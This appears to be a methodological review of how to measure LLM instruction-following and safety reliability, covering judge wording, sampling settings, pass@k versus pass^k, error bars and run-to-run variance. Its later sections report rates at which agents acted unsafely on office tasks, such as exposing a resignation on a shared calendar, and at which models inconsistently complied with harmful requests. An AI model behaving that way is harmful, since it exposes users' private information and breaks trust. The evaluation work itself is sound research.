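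Zhan and colleagues also tried three wordings of a rule that required bare JSON with certain fields. This time the "avoid" wording did best, at 20.6 percent, while the plain wording scored 13.1 percent. Two Claude models scored zero with all three wordings, probably because the strict parser always rejects something in their output, such as the code fences that Verma often found around Claude Haiku 4.5's JSON. If so, a scorer that strips fences could give quite different results, and the objection about scoring would apply here after all.

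### Do judges depend on wording too?

Replacing a rigid scorer with a judge model helps only if the judge is stable. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results from two different judges on ARC-Challenge, but comparing an answer with a known correct one is easier than deciding whether a summary is coherent.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judge models on 880 items, using pairs of instructions that asked for the same decision. In one pair, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other asked whether it was "accurate", both with a yes or no answer. Each judge received each item four times, twice with each wording. The researchers subtracted the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings. If a judge repeats its verdict 97 percent of the time on identical prompts and 90 percent of the time across the two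 wordings, rewording has lowered its agreement by 7 points.

This correction can make an erratic judge look robust. If a judge often contradicts itself on identical prompts, its agreement is already low and can't fall much further when the prompt changes. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from results where self-agreement was below 90 percent.

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for practical importance. The effect on rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 was roughly three times as large as on any other task. Researchers who use a judge to score fine differences in quality should therefore try more than one wording of the judge's instructions, as well as of the prompts they give to the models under test.

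## How should responses be sampled and combined into a score?

A compliance test produces a grid of passes and failures, with a row for each prompt and a column for each run. The sampling settings affect these results, and the scoring method can determine which model ranks highest.

### Should every model get the same settings?

Greedy decoding applies the same rule to every model and removes most of the variation between runs, so testers need fewer runs. But most people use models with sampling on, which can give a different score. For example, a model that opens with bare JSON in 60 percent of sampled runs would get a pass rate of 100 percent under greedy decoding.

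In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises testers not to lower the temperature just to get steadier scores. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly ranges evenly from one third to 1 across the questions. The model scores 67 percent on average with sampling and 75 percent with greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding is also poorly suited to measuring reliability. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents for industrial maintenance, adopts pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, because industrial users need consistent behaviour. But it runs its agents at temperature zero, which removes most of the variation that pass^k is meant to detect. It also reports only k = 1 by default, which is the ordinary success rate.

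Sampling every model at the same temperature above zero doesn't make their outputs equally random. A model that gives its most likely token a probability of 0.99 will vary much less than one that gives its most likely token 0.6. A shared temperature may also suit some models better than others.

Using the same settings for every model can be impossible. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to run 16 models on programming problems with the same temperature, cutoff for unlikely tokens and length limit. Of the two sampling settings, the Claude models accepted only temperature and o4-mini accepted neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a length limit four times as high as the other models.

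Some services ignore a setting without warning. OpenRouter, for example, resells access to many companies' models. According to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, requests to those models can include a temperature, but it has no effect. A researcher could report a temperature of 0.3 in good faith when the model never used it.

Running each model with its developer's recommended settings compares the products as people normally use them. For many of the newest models, this is the only option. But a difference in scores may come from the settings instead of the models, and a developer can change its defaults at any time.

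Reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model generates before it answers, probably matters more than temperature now. On ComplexIF, switching reasoning on changed one model's score a lot. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists five effort levels for GPT-6 Astra. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on its index at their highest settings.

Effort levels with the same name may not be equivalent, since one company's "max" may use far more tokens than another's. Models also differ in which effort levels and reasoning settings can be combined. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes a Claude model whose reasoning developers can switch off only at "high" effort or below. A fair report therefore gives the effort level, average number of tokens and cost alongside each score.

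For someone choosing a product, it is best to test each model with its recommended settings, at an effort level they can afford. Using the same temperature for every model makes more sense for research on open models, where the tester controls the software.

### One protocol in detail

Liquid AI's *IFBench* page describes how the company runs IFBench, which tests whether models follow unfamiliar rules. The models tested include compressed versions that store their numbers less precisely. Each model answers all 300 prompts five times at temperature 0.6, with no fixed seed, for 1,500 responses in total. The scorer removes the model's reasoning and applies IFBench's loose checks, which allow extras such as an introductory line. An empty response fails. If a model gets stuck repeating itself, the software cuts the response short and scores what remains.

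The published score is the share of the 1,500 responses, five for each of 300 prompts, that obey every rule in their prompt. The protocol is clear and repeatable, and five runs give a steadier average than one. But a score of 80 percent could mean that the model fails every prompt occasionally or that it fails the same 60 prompts every time. Comparing each prompt's results across the five runs would give some evidence about which is true, but the published average doesn't include this information.

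### Five ways to score the same runs

| Measure | What it counts | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pass rate | The share of all runs that pass | Someone with many different requests who can tolerate scattered failures |
| pass@k | The probability that at least one of k runs passes | Someone who can retry and recognise a good response, such as a programmer with automatic tests |
| pass^k | The probability that all k runs pass | Someone who handles the same kind of case repeatedly, such as an airline processing refunds |
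| Majority vote | Whether the most common answer among k runs is right | Someone who can pay for several runs and needs a short answer, such as a label |
| Worst case | Whether a prompt passes in every run the tester collected | Someone who can't accept any observed failure |

The worst-case score is the same as pass^k when k equals the number of runs, so it gets stricter as testers add runs. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) calculates pass^k this way, with three runs per task on one benchmark and two on another, so its results on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

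Majority voting works only if separate runs can produce the same answer. Ten runs may produce the same label or date, but they won't produce the same 400-word blog post. Wang (2025) also points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that voting changes the expected score, whereas averaging more runs doesn't. A majority-vote score therefore describes the model together with the voting procedure, and it misleads anyone who plans to use a single response.

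Some measures fall between pass@k and pass^k. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes one that requires a chosen share of the k runs to succeed, such as eight out of ten. This suits someone who can accept a few failures.

### Two models that both average 90 percent

Suppose model A has a 90 percent chance of passing each of 100 prompts on each run, while model B always passes 90 of the prompts and never passes the other ten.

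| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@10 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^10 | 35% | 90% |
| Majority vote of five runs | 99% | 90% |
| At least eight of ten runs pass | 93% | 90% |
| Pass rate on the worst prompt | 90% | 0% |

A's pass^10 is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 0.35. For the majority vote, we assume that A is right whenever at least three of the five runs are right, which has a probability of 0.991.

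A is better for a developer who can check responses and retry, because a second or third attempt will nearly always work. Retrying does not help with B, though its failures are predictable enough to plan around. B is better for anyone who needs the same request to work every time, unless that request resembles one of the ten. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends the measure whose definition of failure is closest to what counts as failure in actual use.

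Real models fall between A and B. *One Success Isn't Reliability* ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking under a company's policy.

| Model | Mean pass rate | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Tasks that Claude Opus 5 never failed accounted for 71 percent of its successes, compared with 21 percent for Qwen. If Claude had instead had the same 66.5 percent chance of success on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on only 0.03 percent of tasks. Qwen succeeded at least once on 89.4 percent of the tasks (its pass@20). It always succeeded on about 11 percent, never succeeded on another 11 percent, and was inconsistent on the remaining 78 percent. Some of that inconsistency may come from the simulated customer, whose messages also vary.

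### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

Testers never know a model's true pass rate on a prompt, so they estimate pass^k from the runs they have. Raising the observed pass rate to the power k gives estimates that are too high on average. Suppose a model passes a prompt half the time, so its true pass^2 is 0.25. In two runs, it passes both with probability 0.25 and exactly one with probability 0.5. Squaring the observed pass rates gives an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.375.

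Yao and colleagues give an estimate that is correct on average. If c of n runs succeed, it is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs, six of which contain two successes, so the estimate is 0.6. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k). Testers calculate the estimate for each prompt and average the results.

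An estimate for one prompt can still be far off. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. Its estimated pass^8 is C(8, 8) ÷ C(10, 8), or 1/45 (2.2 percent). The paper describes this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80 percent, that chance is 0.8^8, or about 17 percent.

The estimate is right only on average. With ten runs, it can be 0 (seven or fewer successes), 2.2 percent (eight), 20 percent (nine) or 100 percent (ten). For an agent with an 80 percent success rate, these values average 17 percent when weighted by how often each would occur. Estimating the score for a single prompt therefore takes many more runs than k, while an average over hundreds of prompts can be reasonably accurate with fewer runs per prompt.

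The formula also needs at least k runs per prompt. With five runs, a tester can estimate pass^5, but estimating pass^10 requires further assumptions about how pass rates vary between prompts.

Pass@k can be unstable too. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) ran 11 models 80 times on four sets of competition mathematics problems and measured how many runs each method needed before its ranking settled on the 80-run ranking. On one set, ranking by average score took about 27 runs and ranking by pass@k took about 49. On another, they took about 44 and 70. However, the 80-run ranking was based on averages. Pass@k should rank a model differently if it benefits unusually from retries, so some of the disagreement may reflect this difference rather than instability.

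### How precise is an average?

A test uses a limited number of prompts and runs, and both limits add uncertainty to the score. If a model's true pass rate on one prompt is p, the variance of a single run is p(1 − p). Averaging K independent runs reduces it to p(1 − p) ÷ K.

Prompts also differ in difficulty. Let V be the variance of p across the kinds of prompt the test is meant to represent, and let W be the average of p(1 − p). The variance of the average result on a randomly chosen prompt is then V + W ÷ K. Averaging N independently chosen prompts divides this by N, and the square root gives the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

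standard error = √((V + W ÷ K) ÷ N)

Using more prompts reduces the error from both V, the variance between prompts, and W, the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Using more runs per prompt reduces only the error from W. For pass-or-fail results, V and W always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the mean pass rate. Two models with the same mean therefore have the same standard error with one run per prompt, but additional runs may reduce it much more for one model than for the other.

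Models A and B are the two extremes. A's pass rate is the same on every prompt, so V = 0 and W = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. B always gives the same result on the same prompt, so V = 0.09 and W = 0.

| Runs on each of 100 prompts | Standard error for A | Standard error for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |

Ten runs make A's score about three times as precise but make B's no more precise, because new runs of B give the tester no new information. Miller works through a case between these extremes, in which pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs reduce the variance of the score by a third, four runs by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

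Lowering the temperature doesn't get around this limit. In Miller's example, greedy decoding on true-or-false questions removes W but raises V from 1/12 to 1/4, because the model now always passes or always fails the questions it used to pass only some of the time, in effect behaving like B.

All this assumes that the tester wants to predict performance on new prompts. If the test contains every prompt that matters, such as a company's 100 standard forms, differences between the prompts do not add error. The standard error is then √(W ÷ (N × K)), which is zero for B. Researchers should state whether their error bars apply to new prompts or only to the prompts tested.

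To calculate the standard error for new prompts, testers can average the runs of each prompt, take the standard deviation of those averages, and divide it by the square root of the number of prompts. Treating every run as a separate prompt can make the standard error too small. For a model that scores 50 percent under Liquid AI's protocol, counting all 1,500 responses as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points, but the correct figure is 2.9 points if the model's results never vary between runs.

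### Comparing two models on the same prompts

If two models answer the same prompts, some of the uncertainty cancels out. A hard set of prompts will lower both scores, so it affects the gap between them less than it affects either score. A *paired comparison* uses this by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each prompt, then calculating the standard error of those differences. Miller expresses the benefit in terms of r, the correlation between the two models' results:

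SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂

Suppose two models' scores each have a standard error of 3 points. If the results are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference between the scores is 4.2 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 3 points without sampling more responses.

Some differences between models are too small to distinguish from chance, even with pairing. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.1 points, with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.6. If the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, pairing would reduce the standard error of the difference from 2.5 to 1.8 points, so the lead could still easily be due to chance.

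Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that, with one run per prompt, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. That standard error is √(m(1 − m) ÷ N), where m is the score and N is the number of prompts. On a test with 300 prompts and scores near 50 percent, it is 2.9 points, so a gap of less than about 5.7 points is within the 95 percent margin of error. Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and it isn't clear whether the approximation holds as well for compliance.

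Repeated runs are also more useful in paired comparisons. Pairing cancels much of the difference in difficulty between prompts, but not the random variation in each model's runs. Wang found that this random variation usually made up most of the variation that remained. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of typical models could detect was 11 points. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with many runs per problem reduced it to between 2 and 4.

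Miller's formula for planning a paired test gives the number of prompts as

N = 7.85 × (D + W₁ ÷ K + W₂ ÷ K) ÷ d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, D is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two models' true pass rates, and W₁ and W₂ are their values of W. The 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none.

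In one example, Miller calculates that a test needs 969 prompts to detect a 3-point difference between two models whose responses have no random variation, but the calculation contains an arithmetic error. With the stated variances of 1/12 and correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference in scores should be 1/12, not 1/9, so 727 prompts are enough. Even so, most tests of format or rule compliance are too small to detect a 3-point difference with one run per prompt.

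For measures such as pass^k, testers can use a *bootstrap* to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between models. Software draws N prompts at random from the test, allowing repeats, and keeps every run of each prompt it draws. It recalculates the difference, repeats the whole process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. Drawing individual runs instead of whole prompts would make the range misleading.

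### When prompts resemble each other

The formulas so far treat each prompt as an independent sample, but many tests contain groups of related prompts, such as the ten versions of each request that Dong and colleagues wrote for reliable@k. Because failures cluster in particular requests, ten versions of one request provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for this. When groups are the same size, testers can get nearly the same result by treating each group's average as a single observation. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

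Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates affects the variability of a score, using school mathematics problems made by changing the details of a template. A score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Error bars that ignored the templates barely changed, and 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

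The usual approximation is that grouping multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (g − 1) × ρ), where g is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Qiu found a correlation of 0.74 for the mathematics templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. Spreading a test over many sources therefore matters much more for the mathematics templates than for the programming tasks.

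IFBench has 300 prompts but only 58 kinds of rule, or about five prompts per kind. If results within each kind had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error for predicting performance on new kinds of rule would be about 1.5 times the figure you get by treating every prompt as independent. Nobody seems to have published the actual correlation, though anyone with the prompt-level results could calculate it.

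### Error bars for small tests

Testers usually calculate a 95 percent confidence interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the score. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this method for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it works badly with fewer than a few hundred prompts.

When a model passes all 20 prompts in a test, the observed variance is zero, so the usual method gives a confidence interval from 100 to 100 percent. This wrongly implies that the model never fails. The *Wilson interval*, which is designed for pass-or-fail results, runs from 84 to 100 percent.

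A Bayesian method gives nearly the same answer. It starts by assuming that every pass rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then updates on the results. After c passes on n prompts, its best estimate of the pass rate is (c + 1) ÷ (n + 2), or 21/22 here. Bowyer and colleagues also provide versions for paired comparisons and grouped prompts. In their simulations of small grouped tests, only the Bayesian method that modelled the groups produced accurate ranges.

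Those simulations gave the Bayesian methods an advantage, because the researchers drew the true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the methods assume. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were generally still at least as accurate as the usual ones. The difference is also modest for medium-sized tests. With 100 prompts, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true score 92.5 percent of the time. Miller's approach is fine for a benchmark with a thousand independent prompts, but a company with 30 test cases should use a Wilson or Bayesian interval.

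Hariri and colleagues also recommend Bayesian credible intervals. With a uniform prior, their method always ranks models in the same order as the mean pass rate, so its main benefit is the intervals. These cover only the uncertainty from repeated runs on a fixed set of questions, not how the model would do on new ones.

### How much can repeated runs buy?

Zhou, Wen and colleagues tested how much repeated runs improve precision. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with two prompts per problem and five runs per prompt, at a temperature of 0.3 where possible. They scored all 15,840 responses with LeetCode's own tests.

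Unlimited repeats can reduce the variance of a score by at most a factor of (V + W) ÷ V. The median factor across models was 1.34, which would make the error bars only 14 percent narrower, and the model that benefited most would see them narrow by 23 percent. The models behaved much more like B than A, either passing all five runs or failing all five on about 80 percent of the problems.

The study also shows that pooling all the runs gives misleading error bars. Treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 separate results made the error bars about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems themselves. With correct error bars and paired comparisons, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbours in the ranking could have been due to chance.

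These results conflict less than they seem to with Wang's finding that repeats are valuable, because the two studies mostly measure different things. The 14 percent limit applies to one model's score, where differences in difficulty dominate, while Wang compared two models, where pairing removes much of that variation. Temperature also matters. On one programming benchmark, Wang found that differences between prompts dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and random variation dominated at 0.8, while total variation stayed about the same. Zhou, Wen and colleagues caution that their limit applies only to their benchmark and temperature.

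### Dividing a budget between prompts and runs

If suitable prompts are free, the best way to measure a mean pass rate is to run as many as possible once each. Here are three ways to spend 1,000 responses:

| Plan | Standard error for A | Standard error for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 run each | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 200 prompts, 5 runs each | 0.9 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 runs each | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |

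Using more prompts is never worse in this example, and for B it is much better. But good prompts usually cost money to write and check. If a new prompt costs P and a response costs R, N prompts with K runs each cost N × (P + K × R). For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when

K = √((W ÷ V) × (P ÷ R))

For the programming problems, W ÷ V was about 0.28. If a new problem costs as much as 100 responses, the best number of runs per problem is √(0.28 × 100), or about five. Using slightly too few or too many runs does little harm. Zhou, Wen and colleagues calculate that if problems were ten times as expensive as assumed, using five runs instead of the ideal 16 would make the error bars only 1.3 percent wider.

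A paired comparison can justify many more runs. The same formula applies, with D in place of V, W₁ + W₂ in place of W, and R as the combined cost of one response from each model. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang's results imply that (W₁ + W₂) ÷ D is typically above 4. If a new problem costs 100 times R, at least 20 runs would be worthwhile.

Many testers use an existing benchmark and can't add prompts. They should run every prompt once before repeating any, then use any remaining runs for repeats. A pilot with two or three runs per prompt is enough for rough estimates of V and W, which show whether more runs would help. To estimate W, testers calculate the observed p(1 − p) for each prompt, multiply it by K ÷ (K − 1), and average the results. To estimate V, they subtract W ÷ K from the variance of the prompts' observed pass rates.

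The measure can also determine how many runs are needed. A company that cares about pass^10 needs at least ten runs per prompt, even if it has to use fewer prompts and accept a less precise average. It should also decide in advance how much weight to give each kind of prompt, since weighting mostly by text records changed which model ranked first in the Structured Output Benchmark.

Publishing the whole grid of passes and failures lets readers calculate whichever measure they need and helps later testers plan. Qiu used public task-by-task results from ten earlier systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, to predict how much precision a tester would lose by drawing 40 tasks from only a few software projects. When the tasks came from two or more projects, the predictions were within 3 percent of the typical result for 119 other systems. Predictions based on only three earlier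 systems were nearly as accurate.

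## What can be concluded from a single response?

A single response to a prompt doesn't show whether the model would respond the same way to that prompt again. This applies both when a person judges a new model by its reply to one prompt and when a benchmark runs hundreds of prompts once each and reports the share of responses that comply. The benchmark can still measure the model's average pass rate quite well.

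### One response to one prompt

Suppose one model complies with a rule 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent of the time, and a tester gets one response from each. Both comply with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, so the test ends in a tie 74 percent of the time. The better model wins 18 percent of the time and the worse one 8 percent, so the worse model wins 8 of every 26 tests that don't end in a tie, or 31 percent.

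A single success also says very little about how often a model fails. A model that fails 94 percent of the time still succeeds in 6 percent of runs, so at the usual 5 percent level, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. If a model fails with probability p, it gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave open:

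upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n once n reaches about 30.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

One failure is equally weak evidence of how often a model complies, since the rate could still be almost 95 percent. But it does prove that the model can fail, however many clean responses follow. If a developer's program crashes when the model puts "Sure!" before its JSON, one such response is reason enough to add a check.

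Even this conclusion depends on correct scoring. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), one author rescored 200 responses without seeing the judge model's labels and disagreed with about a fifth of the judge's verdicts of "unsafe". Someone should therefore read a response that was scored as a failure before drawing conclusions from it.

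A passing run shows that a coding agent fixed the bug this time, but not that its method was sound. *AgentLens* (2026) found that 10.7 percent of coding agents' successful runs reached a correct fix through a weak process. The share ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 percent across eight models.

One response is more informative if the tester knows that the model's results rarely change between runs. In the LeetCode study by Zhou, Wen and colleagues, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems. On problems like those, the result of one run usually predicts the results of the next four.

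### One response to each of many prompts

Using more prompts makes it much easier to pick the better model. If two models with pass rates of 90 and 80 percent each answer 100 prompts once, the worse model scores higher only about 2 percent of the time. But the scores don't show whether a model occasionally fails each prompt or always fails the same few.

Researchers still publish tests that record only one response per request, partly because repeated runs are expensive. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,290 cybersecurity requests and recorded one attempt at each. Some requests asked for an analysis of a security flaw, and others for code that demonstrates or exploits one. They acknowledge that they can't measure how much individual responses vary, but argue that averaging over many tasks still gives meaningful results.

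One response per request is a fair way to estimate a model's average compliance rate. Five of the seven closed models refused all 860 requests for code, so by the 3/n rule, each of these models probably has an average compliance rate below about 0.35 percent on similar requests. The real limit is somewhat higher because the requests came in pairs about the same flaw. But Claude Opus 4.8 refused some of these requests and accepted others, and one attempt at each can't show whether it would refuse the same ones next time.

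### How much do single-run scores vary?

Studies of run-to-run variation seem to disagree. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used three open models, each in two agent programs and at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 task attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the gap. They warn that an apparent improvement of two or three points may be noise.

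Other researchers found much less variation. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) asked three models 993 exam questions about Scrum, a method of organising software teams. Over five runs with the same prompt, each model's scores differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 points, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on six Arabic language models, describes three runs of each model on each benchmark, in which almost 90 percent of the results varied by less than one point.

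Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies report variation. Ten runs will usually show a bigger gap between the best and worst scores than three runs, even if the models are equally stable. Standard deviations are easier to compare across different numbers of runs.

They still depend on the number of prompts, N, because the standard deviation between runs is √(W ÷ N). Working backwards from the published figures gives W, the average variance between runs of the same prompt, which can't exceed 0.25:

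| Test | Prompts | Standard deviation between runs | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (median) | 500 | 1.5 points | 0.11 |
| Arabic questions about long documents | 100 | 3.1 points | 0.10 |
| Arabic version of IFEval | 404 | 0.9 points | 0.03 |
| Scrum questions | 993 | 0.1 to 0.6 points | 0.001 to 0.03 |
| Arabic school and university exam questions | About 14,000 | Up to 0.2 points | Up to 0.06 |

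SWE-bench and the long-document test have nearly the same W, but scores on the long-document test vary twice as much because it has only 100 questions. Scores on the large Arabic exam are stable mainly because it has many questions. If it had only 100, their standard deviation could be as high as 2.4 points.

The type of task explains much of the rest. Scrum questions have short answers that a model has usually either learned or not. A coding agent takes many steps, and an early difference can change every later step. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched more widely and succeeded.

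This variation matters more when the models' scores are close. With their best prompts, the three models in the Scrum study scored about 97, 92 and 91 percent, so chance was unlikely to change which model ranked first. On SWE-bench, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an agent that is truly two points better than another would score lower in about 17 percent of single-run comparisons. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply to the same 500 tasks. Predicting performance on new tasks also requires testing on more tasks.

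Very small tests can give badly wrong results. Jarmak describes a comparison on five coding tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054, entirely because of a 0.300 lead on one task. After three new runs of every task, the overall lead was only 0.0035, and the two configurations scored the same on the task that had produced the original lead.

### When there are many good answers

Chance plays a larger part when a prompt has many acceptable responses. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle. They used ten versions of the prompt and collected 100 responses to each version from each model, or 12,000 in total. They then worked out how much of the variance in the results came from each source:

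| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated responses from the same model to the same prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |

These percentages depend on which models and prompts the researchers chose. If the models were more similar, chance would explain a larger share of the variance even if each one were just as predictable.

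It is easier to interpret the figures as the risk of ranking two models wrongly. If you picked two of the 12 at random and compared one response from each to the same prompt, you would get their order wrong about 13 percent of the time for originality and 20 percent for the number of ideas. (This is a rough estimate that assumes normally distributed scores.)

Compliance was much steadier. One version of the prompt banned colons, and 99.99 percent of the ideas contained none. Responses had about 48 ideas on average, so fewer than 1 percent of responses can have broken the rule. A single response would almost always show that the models usually follow this rule, but it would be a poor guide to how many ideas a model usually gives.

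### Steady averages, changing answers

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of refusals, found that 1.0 to 4.3 percent of verdicts changed between runs even with greedy decoding. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, but one of the study's main measures still moved by 0.01 to 0.06.

The effect is much larger in the SWE-bench runs. In one agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on average, and its ten scores all fell between 31.6 and 37.0 percent. But it solved 52.9 percent of the tasks in at least one of five attempts and only 15.5 percent in all five, so five attempts would produce a mix of successes and failures on more than a third of the tasks. A single run therefore estimates the average fairly well but doesn't reliably show which tasks the agent can solve.

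Some newer models also behave inconsistently. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 110 ordinary office requests in which a mistake could cause harm. In one, the agent had to schedule a meeting about an employee's departure without revealing the resignation on a shared calendar. An attempt counted as safe if the agent completed the task without harm or stopped to ask the user.

GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7 percent of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3 percent, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1 percent. DeepSeek was safe at least once on 51.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 46.4 percent for Gemini, so DeepSeek ranks above Gemini if one safe attempt is enough. DeepSeek's behaviour varied on 43 percent of the tasks, and a single attempt at any of these could have been either safe or unsafe.

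These figures exaggerate the risk in everyday office work because Li and colleagues built the test from tasks that had led GPT-5.6 Sol to act unsafely in two of three runs. Judge errors also add up over repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe attempts, a safe agent would pass all five attempts only about 90 percent of the time.

### Would the model refuse again?

A refusal can depend on chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model. Some of these changes came from the judge's labelling rather than the model's responses.

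The models were least consistent when it was unclear whether a request was harmful. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. 89.3 percent of the requests about copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from many runs 92.5 percent of the time. The match rate was 98.7 percent with greedy decoding and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. However, a verdict based on the most common label can hide occasional compliance. If a model refuses a dangerous request 19 times and helps once, a single response will match the usual verdict 95 percent of the time, but a safety team needs to know about the one time it helped.

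Larsen recommends one to ten samples per request, depending on the temperatures used. That is enough to find the usual verdict, but a failure that happens in 5 percent of runs has a 60 percent chance of not appearing in ten runs.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for agents on long tasks, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3 percent of the test's configurations in a single run and 11 percent at least once in ten runs. For the much older GPT-4o, the figures were 23 and 51 percent. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 3 percent chance of failing each configuration in every run, it would have failed about 26 percent of them at least once in ten runs, so its failures must be concentrated in certain configurations.

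### Failures that a short test misses

A prompt that causes a failure 1 percent of the time will produce no failures in five runs about 95 percent of the time. To find out how common such prompts are, Broadwater and Broadwater gave Qwen 2.5 7B 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test. They ran each prompt five times, then another 150 times in a separate test.

| | 5 runs per prompt | 150 runs per prompt |
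|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 7.50% | 7.54% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe response | 771 | 1,554 |

The short test measured the average almost exactly but missed about half of the prompts that later failed. Of the 4,923 prompts that had no failures in five runs, 790 (16 percent) failed at least once in the longer test.

Judge errors could account for some of these failures. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, it would flag 14 percent of perfectly safe prompts at least once in 150 runs. False alarms were probably rarer than that, because only 3.8 percent of the clean prompts for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, later failed. Even if every one of those failures was a judge error, the false alarm rate would be about one in 4,000.

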